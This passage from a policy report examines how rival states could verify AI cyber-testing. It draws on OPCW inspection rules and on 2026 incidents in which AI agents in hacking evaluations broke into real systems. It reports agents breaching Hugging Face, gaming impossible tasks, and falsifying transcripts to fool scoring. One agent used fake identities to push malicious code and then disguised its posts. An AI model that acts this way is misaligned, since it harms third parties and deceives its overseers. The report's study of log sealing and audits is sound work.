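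The OPCW's confidentiality rules go further than the secrecy promises UNSCOM's inspectors signed. OPCW inspectors may ask only for information they need, and may not record what they learn by accident or pass anything to any state. Their secrecy agreements run for five years after they leave. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an OPCW employee gains access to confidential information about it, and some sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the site. The OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008) grades information by the damage its disclosure could do and the advantage it could give to someone else.

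The Director-General can discipline an inspector who leaks and, in a serious case, waive the inspector's immunity from prosecution. These penalties only work if someone discovers the leak. Limits on what inspectors collect give stronger protection, because a file that never leaves the laboratory can't be used to choose targets.

### What the inspections can miss

An honest account of declared sites doesn't show that a state has declared all of its sites. Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), a transcript, records a UN briefing on Syria, which joined the treaty in 2013. According to the briefing, at least two places the OPCW visited in 2025 could be sites Syria should have declared. The OPCW had not yet established what happened at these places, and further visits were on hold because of the conflict in the region.

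The treaty's lists of chemicals, called schedules, can also become outdated. The treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but its routine checks depend on these schedules. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) notes that members first amended them in 2019, when they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. For more than twenty years before that, a laboratory could have worked on those agents without having to declare them under the Schedule 1 rules.

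### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also permits protective work and limits biological agents to types and quantities that fit a peaceful purpose. But it sets no numerical ceiling and has no inspectors. A ceiling would mean little, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a very small sample. Members have agreed to exchange yearly reports on their biodefence programmes, but nobody verifies them.

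Negotiators worked for six years on an agreement that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence and commercial secrets. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that Pentagon specialists had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment. The Pentagon had also planned to produce a more dangerous form of anthrax.

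Officials said the projects were defensive, meant to show how the bomb would perform, whether terrorists could build such a factory unnoticed and whether the American vaccine would stop the new anthrax. Critics replied that the treaty bans weapons built to deliver germs and that other governments would never accept the same explanation from a rival. Both sides had a reasonable case, and the treaty gave them no way to settle the dispute. An inspector could have confirmed what the factory was growing but could not have established why the CIA built the bomb by measuring it. Officials also told the newspaper that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the inspection agreement, as Coe and Vaynman's model would predict.

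### Which rules would work for AI testing

An AI model is more like a microbe than a nerve agent, because it can be copied without depleting the original stock. A stock check can show that a kilogram of nerve agent is missing, but it can't show that someone has copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An agreement can limit how many copies each participant may hold, but counting the declared copies can't verify compliance.

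A limit on computing power is the best substitute for the one-tonne ceiling, because chips are physical objects that are expensive and use a lot of electricity. A shared testing site could declare its chips and its planned hours of work. Inspectors could count the chips, compare the power use with the plan and perhaps check samples of the computing work. This would limit how many copies of a model could run at the site and for how long, but it would not limit copies running elsewhere. The ceiling might also have to be very low to matter, since a single successful break-in may need no more computing power than the test used to rehearse it.

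Declared sites and permitted purposes would also work for AI systems, provided the parties define the purposes by activities that leave a record. Instead of declaring "protective research", each party would file a list of models, tasks and dates in advance, much as states file yearly plans with the OPCW. The parties would need to revise this list far more often than Schedule 1, because new AI abilities appear within months.

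Routine visits alone would work less well for AI testing sites than for chemical laboratories. A laboratory that cheats may leave residues that a swab can find weeks later, whereas an operator with full control of a computer can erase its logs within the 24 hours' notice. Inspectors would therefore need records made continuously between visits by equipment that the host can examine but can't alter. The treaty already permits permanent instruments and seals, and its rule that the host may check the inspectors' devices could apply unchanged.

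Managed access needs the most rethinking for AI. A chemical laboratory can switch off its computers during an inspection to protect unrelated secrets, because the inspectors are there to examine the chemicals. An AI testing site couldn't do this, since inspectors would need to examine the computers. The host would need a way to show which tasks a machine ran without revealing the model, and covering equipment or closing doors wouldn't achieve that.

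## The 2026 incidents in which AI tests attacked real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to explain to outsiders that AI agents had attacked real computers and people during tests of the agents' hacking ability. AI agents are models that use software tools to work through long tasks on their own. All three organisations said that nobody had intended the attacks. The victims had little reason to doubt this, but a rival state would have wanted proof.

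### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had got into some of its internal systems and reached datasets and credentials, such as access keys. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had logged more than 17,000 events but did not know which model the agents were using. It reported the attack to law enforcement. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still referred only to "the attacker".

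The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates the break-in to 11–13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test.

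OpenAI took several days to realise that it was responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On 19 July its own monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research systems, and staff stopped the ExploitGym runs. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the break-in, and its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

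Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the earlier warnings described in OpenAI's report. In late May an internal team saw agents passing messages to each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal server, so they took it offline, then restarted the hacking tests two days later. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages. A suspicious government would still notice that some staff knew the agents were breaking the rules and let the testing continue. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to claim that nobody knew, even though letting the tests continue is not the same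 as ordering an attack on Hugging Face.

### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI invited two American research non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days at OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August. The investigators worked with about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

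About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. The agents were told to attack a particular piece of test software through one specified flaw, and that any other approach would fail. Many of these tasks were impossible, so the agents looked for ways to fool the scoring system. Based on their written reasoning, they seem to have entered Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Hugging Face had concluded from its own evidence that they wanted to steal the answers, which is a similar but somewhat different motive.

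The investigators saw far more than an injured party normally would, but OpenAI controlled the terms. It limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the shorter period.) The agreement excluded the strength of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report and allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise.

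The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's servers themselves. They first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided a much fuller set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first. They could not query the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

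There was too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues analysed it with agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. They found errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had misled them. A rival state would have a serious objection to letting a model involved in the attack help analyse the evidence.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Their caution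 is understandable, because OpenAI could have refused any investigation. But investigators who depend on companies for future invitations would struggle to convince a hostile government.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into a real organisation. These runs affected three organisations, and the earliest incident dated from April. All six involved the test environment of Irregular, an outside contractor.

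Four of the runs affected one organisation. The contractor had invented a target company whose name matched a real company's website address, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching several hundred rows of its data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model then used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

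In every case, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The models' written reasoning shows that they responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging because the research model was the newest, but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

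Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the attacks. Without Anthropic's review they might never have learned of them, and a rival state in the same position would not have known there was anything to investigate.

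### The British institute's 122 runs

AISI is part of the British government, so its case comes closest to one state's machines attacking targets in another. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs comparing seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

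In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, but it had not expected the agents to act against real people. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI notified GitHub, the site that hosted the project, before publishing its report, which *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quoted on 5 August.

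AISI couldn't say for certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. That uncertainty affects any judgement about the agent but matters less to an injured state, which would mainly want to know whether British officials had sent the agent.

### What an injured state could have verified

The table below shows what a rival state could have established if it had been the victim. The answers on human orders and the logs assume the state could see the published findings.

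| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three cases | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose machines acted? | A server name pointed to OpenAI; matching credentials confirmed the link | Probably unknown until Anthropic gave notice | Hard to trace where the agent used Tor; AISI identified itself |
| Did a human order it? | Outsiders examined instructions and reasoning, and reported no such order | Anthropic's account only, with a METR review planned | AISI's account only, with a METR review planned |
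| Were the logs complete? | Slightly over 90% of agents' activity on the board, by the outsiders' estimate | No outside estimate published | No outside estimate published |
| How long before the tester told the public? | Eight days after the break-in ended | Three months or more for the earliest case | About eight days after detection |

Knowing which machine an attack came from does not always show who launched it. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a third party's computer, so tracing the connection back one step would have led an investigator to another victim. Hugging Face learned more because it recovered some of the agents' logs from that computer. The decisive evidence came when two companies compared lists of stolen credentials, which hostile governments might well refuse to do during a crisis.

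Early denials would have been unreliable too. If a government had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether it was behind the attack, the company could have sincerely but wrongly said no. An incident hotline between governments would have delivered that answer faster, but not made it more accurate. Schneier thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model and the company behind it had been Chinese. He may be right, since five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's.

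### Why an accident and a disguised attack look alike

A government could break into a rival's network and claim that the operation was a hacking test that had gone wrong. The victim would find much the same evidence as after a real accident, including stolen credentials, thousands of automated actions and perhaps a connection to a testing organisation. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had noticed that the agents appeared to be using a tool built for security research, but a spy could use the same kind of tool as a genuine tester.

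The choice of files helps somewhat to distinguish an attempt to cheat on a test from espionage. OpenAI's agents accessed customer datasets connected with hacking tests and apparently left other customer datasets alone, which fits cheating better than ordinary espionage. But they also took source code and credentials for internal systems, which a spy would want, and a careful attacker could copy a few test files to support a cover story.

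The instructions alone may not show whether an attack was deliberate either. Anthropic told its models to attack fictional targets on a closed network. Someone who wanted to attack a real company could give a model the same instructions, knowing that the company existed and that the network was open. To tell the difference, an investigator would have to find out who chose the target's name, who approved the network settings and what they knew at the time.

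A tester could also knowingly allow attacks without ordering them. It may know that its agents tend to break out, and keep running them because the results are valuable or because the likely victims are rivals. Since there would be no instruction to attack, the evidence would be earlier alerts and the reasons staff gave for continuing, such as the advice at OpenAI on 27 June. The reviewers OpenAI invited had no mandate to judge the decision to continue.

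### Records that would separate them

The most useful single record would be the complete run instructions, which the tester would fix before the run began. They would include the task, the permitted targets, the network settings and anything a person sent to the agents later. The tester could compute a hash of this file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and deposit it with the rival or a neutral body. The rival would learn almost nothing from the hash. After an incident, the tester would hand over the file and the rival could check that it produced the same hash.

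Network logs can be sealed in the same way, hour by hour. Each new fingerprint should also cover the one before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, Lₙ)

Here Lₙ is the log for hour n, H is the function that computes the fingerprint, and hₙ is the fingerprint that the tester deposits. If someone later deletes or rewrites an hour of the log, the fingerprints for that hour and all later ones will no longer match the deposited ones. The tester can't replace the deposited fingerprints because someone else already holds them.

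Sealing a log shows that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that it was accurate when sealed. Wijk and colleagues found that agents at OpenAI had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so that a transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. The cases they found were small, obvious trials, apparently meant to deceive the automatic scoring and not human reviewers, but they could not exclude subtler ones. They also could not rule out edits to the message board, because agents had gained control of its server by 19 July and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. A useful network log therefore has to come from equipment that the agents cannot reach. The victim can then check the log for gaps by looking for connections that appear in its own records but not in the log.

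Such comparisons already provide good evidence that OpenAI's account is broadly true. The transcripts show the agents losing access to Hugging Face on 13 July, which is when Hugging Face says it shut them out. It would be very difficult to invent, in a few weeks, more than a thousand long transcripts that agreed with each other, with the message board and with Hugging Face's logs.

Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. This was a sensible test of coverage, which was its purpose, but it is weaker evidence that no human took part, because a single message could be enough to direct the agents. The board held about 63,000 messages, so the sample had only about a 1 in 630 chance of including any particular one.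 Even if a person had planted ten orders, the chance that the sample included any of them would have been less than 2%. To rule out human involvement, investigators would have to match every message to an agent's transcript, which a computer could largely do if the transcripts were complete.

Investigators could also rerun the test, giving the same model the sealed instructions in a closed copy of the environment. If the model again tries to attack outside systems, it becomes more plausible that the original attack was an accident. The rerun requires the original model, which METR and Redwood could not use. Even a repeat of the attack would not show whether the tester had known what the model would do.

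Answering that question requires access to staff and their correspondence as well as transcripts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to trace misbehaviour back to a model's training and judge whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with a narrower one first to establish basic facts. A government deciding how to respond to an attack may not wait that long, so rivals have a strong reason to agree on the records and the investigators beforehand.

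Full access would also carry risks, because the OpenAI transcripts contain previously unknown software flaws and, in places, another company's credentials. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked. An agreement would therefore need limits on what investigators may record or pass on, like those the OPCW sets for its inspectors.

### Corrective steps and outside confirmation

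OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the research model. Its August report describes tighter limits on network connections, stronger isolation for risky tests and automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning. Staff are on call at all hours for the most serious alerts and are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Some of this was in place on 26 August, but OpenAI was still extending the monitoring and building tools to halt evaluations across the company.

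Outside confirmation covers only parts of this programme. JFrog, which makes the server software that the agents exploited, helped reproduce the flaws and check the repairs. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings and advise on improvements. OpenAI's own safety group and a committee of its foundation's board reviewed the wider programme, but a rival would not regard either as independent. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An outsider could test this by running the monitor on the stored transcripts, but METR and Redwood's agreement excluded the planned fixes.

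Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on the first day of its review. It promised more continuous monitoring of transcripts and stricter checks on contractors. It was also discussing a review in which METR would see every transcript and be able to run the relevant models. Anthropic was still planning the METR review about a month later, when it published an account of changes it had made. AISI announced finer control over internet access, monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and checks that each task is solvable as intended. It also began an audit of past evaluations. When AISI published its report, it was still settling the scope of its own review by METR.

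All three organisations turned to METR for a review. Using the same reviewer makes the cases easier to compare, but a government that distrusts American institutions would have little reason to accept METR's findings. None of the three announced a role for a reviewer from a rival country.

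## Government testing bodies and the software flaws their tests find

An AI model may do well on a hard hacking test by finding a zero-day in real software. The government that ran the test can then tell the software's maker about the flaw or keep it secret for its own spies and soldiers to use. A rival deciding whether to share such tests would want to know who makes that choice and how closely the testers work with the government's hackers.

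### The American testing centre

The main American testing body is a small office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits a September order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

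The centre is civilian, but other agencies take part in its work. In May 2026 NIST announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to the announcement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from across government may join the tests, some of which can be held in classified environments, and an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce gives regular feedback. When the Commerce Department launched the taskforce in November 2024, its members included the Pentagon and the NSA, the agency that decoded UNSCOM's intercepts. American intelligence staff could therefore have had a way to access models with reduced or removed safeguards before the order of June 2026 gave the NSA a formal role.

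The centre is small and unsettled. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, though Lee and Hedlin give $15 million in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre has also stopped publishing its findings, and Congress began asking why in August. The end of publication may be the biggest loss for a foreign government, because the reports showed at least some of what the centre was testing.

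### What the order of June 2026 assigned

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, in charge of a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST only advises on the design of the process, and the order does not list it among the bodies the director must consult about each decision.

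Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any compulsory licence. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump cancelled the signing of a nearly identical draft in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others lobbied against it.

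Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) quoted a source asking what the government planned to do with a model during those 30 days. The order makes access subject to "appropriate" limits on use and disclosure, but leaves those limits to a framework that the agencies had 60 days to design. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected the agencies to build on CAISI's existing evaluations. In October, Lee and Hedlin were still urging the White House to publish its framework and make it binding. They also thought that the voluntary accord AI companies signed at the White House in September would leave most safety testing to the companies. A foreign government therefore knows which agencies run the American cyber tests, but not the terms on which they run them.

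The order also created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House introduced in July in *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). It collects reports of flaws, checks them and decides which need fixing first. CyberScoop reported that the Treasury manages it, with contributions from CISA, the Defense Department and others. Officials said Gold Eagle would use Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws, according to The National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) cited American news reports in May that the NSA was already testing the model.

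Gold Eagle's declared purpose is defensive, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used flaws from it for an attack. But the order does not forbid this. It limits how agencies may use the models that developers lend them, but does not address the flaws those models find. The clearinghouse's legal basis may also be weak. Smalley, a reporter for The Record, quoted a senior official who said that it depended on a 2015 information-sharing law due to expire in September 2026.

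### Testing bodies in Britain and China

Britain's AISI belongs to the civilian Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the advisory board of its forerunner, a taskforce set up in 2023. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said AISI would work with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. AISI's larger budget, nearly $90 million according to Lee and Hedlin, should let it hire more specialists of its own. But after its 122 test runs in July, a foreign victim would have had good reason to ask what part GCHQ played in them.

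China has no single government body for testing AI. Lee and Hedlin describe oversight as spread across the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the science ministry, the state planning commission and other bodies. Some of these agencies lack technical skill, and many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. A foreign government that wanted assurance about Chinese testing would first have to find out which agency could give it.

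The clearest link between Chinese testing and intelligence is in how China handles software flaws. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which runs one of the country's national flaw databases, is part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The center certifies the security of software and has privileged knowledge of its weaknesses, so its role raises the same suspicion as the NSA's role in American tests.

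### What a harder hacking test would require

Tests made from published flaws are becoming too easy for the best models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, received a request to build a "hard mode" version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that to do this responsibly the company would have to buy such flaws, known as zero-days, on the exploit market. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

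These prices come from Canal, who has a commercial interest in explaining why good tests are expensive, but they are plausible because brokers have publicly offered far more for flaws in popular phones. At Canal's prices, a test with twenty flaws would cost $1–2 million, or 10–20% of the annual budget the Associated Press reports for CAISSI.

Buying zero-days to test AI models raises security problems that matter more than the price. The tester acquires a means of attack and cannot be sure that the seller has not sold it to others. If the tester reports the flaw, the software's maker will fix it, the details will probably become public, and later models may learn them in training. If the tester keeps the flaw secret to preserve the benchmark, everyone who uses the software stays exposed. Canal said that one AI company dismissed his concern and suggested that its model could search the open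 internet for new flaws instead. That would save the purchase price, but the hacking model would be working among real systems, where the summer's accidents happened.

A testing body can have legitimate reasons to keep a test's contents secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose makers withheld the data because models do misleadingly well on tests they have seen. A hacking test needs the same protection. Unlike a leaked chemistry question, which mainly spoils the test, a leaked zero-day lets someone break into a computer.

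### Where a newly found flaw goes

Each of the three countries has published rules for handling flaws like these. The intelligence agencies have an interest in using a flaw, and everyone else has an interest in getting it fixed. Americans call these competing interests "equities."

| | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Vulnerabilities Equities Process charter, 2017 | GCHQ's account of its Equities Process, 2018 | Regulation on flaws in network products, 2021 |
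| Who decides | A board of ten departments and agencies, with the NSA as its secretariat | Expert panel and board led by GCHQ | No decision on disclosure; the software's maker must report |
| Main deadline | Agencies have five business days to object to a proposal; after a decision to disclose, the maker should hear within seven | Starting presumption in favour of disclosure | Maker tells the industry ministry within two days of learning of the flaw |
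| Flaws the state keeps | Review every year | Review at least every year | Not covered |

Suppose a CAISI test finds an unknown flaw in a popular mail server. The Commerce Department has a seat on the American board and could argue for disclosure, but submitting the flaw would also alert the NSA and the CIA to it. The charter exempts flaws from security research that the finder intends to disclose quickly, so a civilian tester could report the flaw directly to the software's maker. The charter also makes exceptions for agreements with outside partners. If the centre had instead bought the flaw from a broker under a promise of secrecy, that promise could keep the case out of the normal process.

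The government publishes little about the results of its process for deciding which flaws to disclose. According to an unclassified report on 2023, it disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which had first come up for decision in earlier years. The report did not give the number it was withholding. The process was evidently still in place in September 2026, when Jason Healey and Daniel called for changes to it in *After the Flood* because AI is producing so many flaws. Daniel oversaw the process in the Obama White House. He and Healey point out that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some flaws because they were so dangerous.

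GCHQ wrote its account five years before AISI's forerunner existed, so it does not cover what happens to flaws the institute finds. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, an independent senior judge who oversees surveillance, also reviews GCHQ's process, but other governments see only what the commissioner publishes.

The Chinese regulation, by contrast, gives the state early knowledge of a flaw without a decision on how to use that knowledge. The industry ministry passes reports to the national emergency response centre and a police-run warning centre. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concluded in 2023 that some of this information reaches the Ministry of State Security. In 2021 the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division. The division's staff had found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and had told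 its developers without promptly telling the ministry.

China's flaw regulation forbids giving details of an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker. If a joint American and Chinese test found a zero-day in the mail server, the Chinese participants could not lawfully share it with their American partners. The regulation is separate from China's cybersecurity law, which was amended with effect from 1 January 2026. The changes that Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone’s ignoring* (2026) lists concern AI governance, enforcement abroad and larger fines.

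AI puts all these rules under strain. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google researchers counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Half of the flaws that AI had probably found would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. A Federal News Network commentary, by a security vendor with an interest in the subject, claims that Mythos alone found thousands of zero-days and that software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of them. If that is even roughly right, a government that can read the queue of flaws awaiting repair can acquire a stockpile without deciding to keep any of them.

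### The case for and against close ties

A hacking test is limited by the skill of its designers, and the NSA and GCHQ employ many of the people who could meet Barnett and Thiergart's standard of outdoing real attackers. The agencies also know from classified sources which methods hostile states are using and which targets they are pursuing. A civilian centre with $10 million a year cannot easily match that knowledge, and without help it might pass a dangerous model as safe.

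Rival governments object that they cannot tell a test of a model's hacking ability from research on targets. To find out whether a model can break into a power station's control system, the NSA would run the model against a copy of that system, and it would do the same if it were planning to cut off another country's electricity. The agency's work can also harm others without its intending to. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, and after thieves published the agency's tool for exploiting it in 2017, others used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

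If a government mainly wants to protect its own country, the argument for close ties is stronger than the argument against them, but the ties are nearly disqualifying if it wants to convince a rival. A state could pursue both aims by keeping its classified tests and running separate ones to share, making claims only about the shared tests.

### Ways to separate testing from attack

The simplest way to separate testing from attack would be to require testers in a shared programme to report every new flaw to the software's maker within, say, seven days. A foreign government could partly check this by asking its own software companies when they received reports and comparing the dates with the test schedule, but it could not check reports about software made elsewhere. The deadline should apply to telling the maker rather than the public, because attackers read announcements too. Google's researchers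 saw one group exploit an AI-found flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups within seven. Even after a prompt report, the tester would still have a working attack until users installed the fix, so a deadline would limit how long a flaw stays useful but would not prevent its use.

A register of fingerprints would make the dates harder to fake. For each flaw the tester would deposit

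c = H(r, F)

with the rival or a neutral body, where F is the report on the flaw, r is a long random number, and H is the same kind of fingerprint function that can seal a test's instructions and logs. The random number stops the rival from guessing likely reports and seeing whether they match. Once the maker has fixed the flaw, the tester releases r and F, and anyone can check them against the dated fingerprint. A foreign state would see how many flaws the tester had entered, how long each took to reach the public, and which old entries remained secret. Such deposits would have helped in China, where the security company Recorded Future found in 2018 that the database run by the intelligence ministry's evaluation centre had changed the publication dates of at least 267 flaws.

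The register's weakness is that a tester can leave a flaw out. A neutral body could look for omissions using flaws that it had already reported to makers and that were still awaiting a fix. It would run the same model on the same software to see which of these the model finds, then check whether they appear in the tester's register. If the tester omits a share p of its findings at random, the chance that all k known flaws appear anyway is

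(1 − p)ᵏ

If a tester omitted one in five findings at random, ten known flaws would all still appear in its results about 11% of the time, and twenty about 1% of the time. But a dishonest tester would withhold the most valuable flaws, so the sample would have to include flaws that an intelligence agency would especially want. The neutral body would then hold a dangerous collection of its own.

A government can announce that its testing body has separate staff and a separate budget, but foreign states will find this harder to verify. They can read the law that creates the body and the budget that funds it, but they cannot see who is on loan from an intelligence agency or who receives the results informally. CAISSI's reported link to the White House, for example, does not appear in its formal structure, and the public learned of it from two anonymous former officials.

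An outside audit could cover some of what the other measures miss. Auditors at the testing site could pick test runs at random, trace each flaw from the log to the register and on to the maker, and report only how many were missing or late. They would leave the details of the flaws at the site, much as sensitive plans can stay in a chemical laboratory under the OPCW's rules. Lee and Hedlin want an industry body or a government agency, rather than the AI companies themselves, to choose and pay the companies' auditors. For a shared test, a rival would reasonably ask for a say in choosing the auditors too, because auditors who answered only to the host government would give the rival little more assurance than that government's own promise.

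None of these separations would stop an intelligence agency from running the same model elsewhere and finding the same flaw. If someone later attacked a Chinese company through a flaw listed in a shared American register, the audit might show that nobody had copied it from the test, but the NSA could still have found it with its own access to the model.

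## Outside evaluators with inside access to AI companies

Private organisations also test unreleased AI models, and some of them work for several competing developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The developers also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each developer a private report, and each developer approved what the public report could disclose about it. Such an evaluator knows more about each developer's models than its rivals do. Each developer has to trust that this information will not reach a rival or help someone mount an attack.

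### What an evaluator could take away

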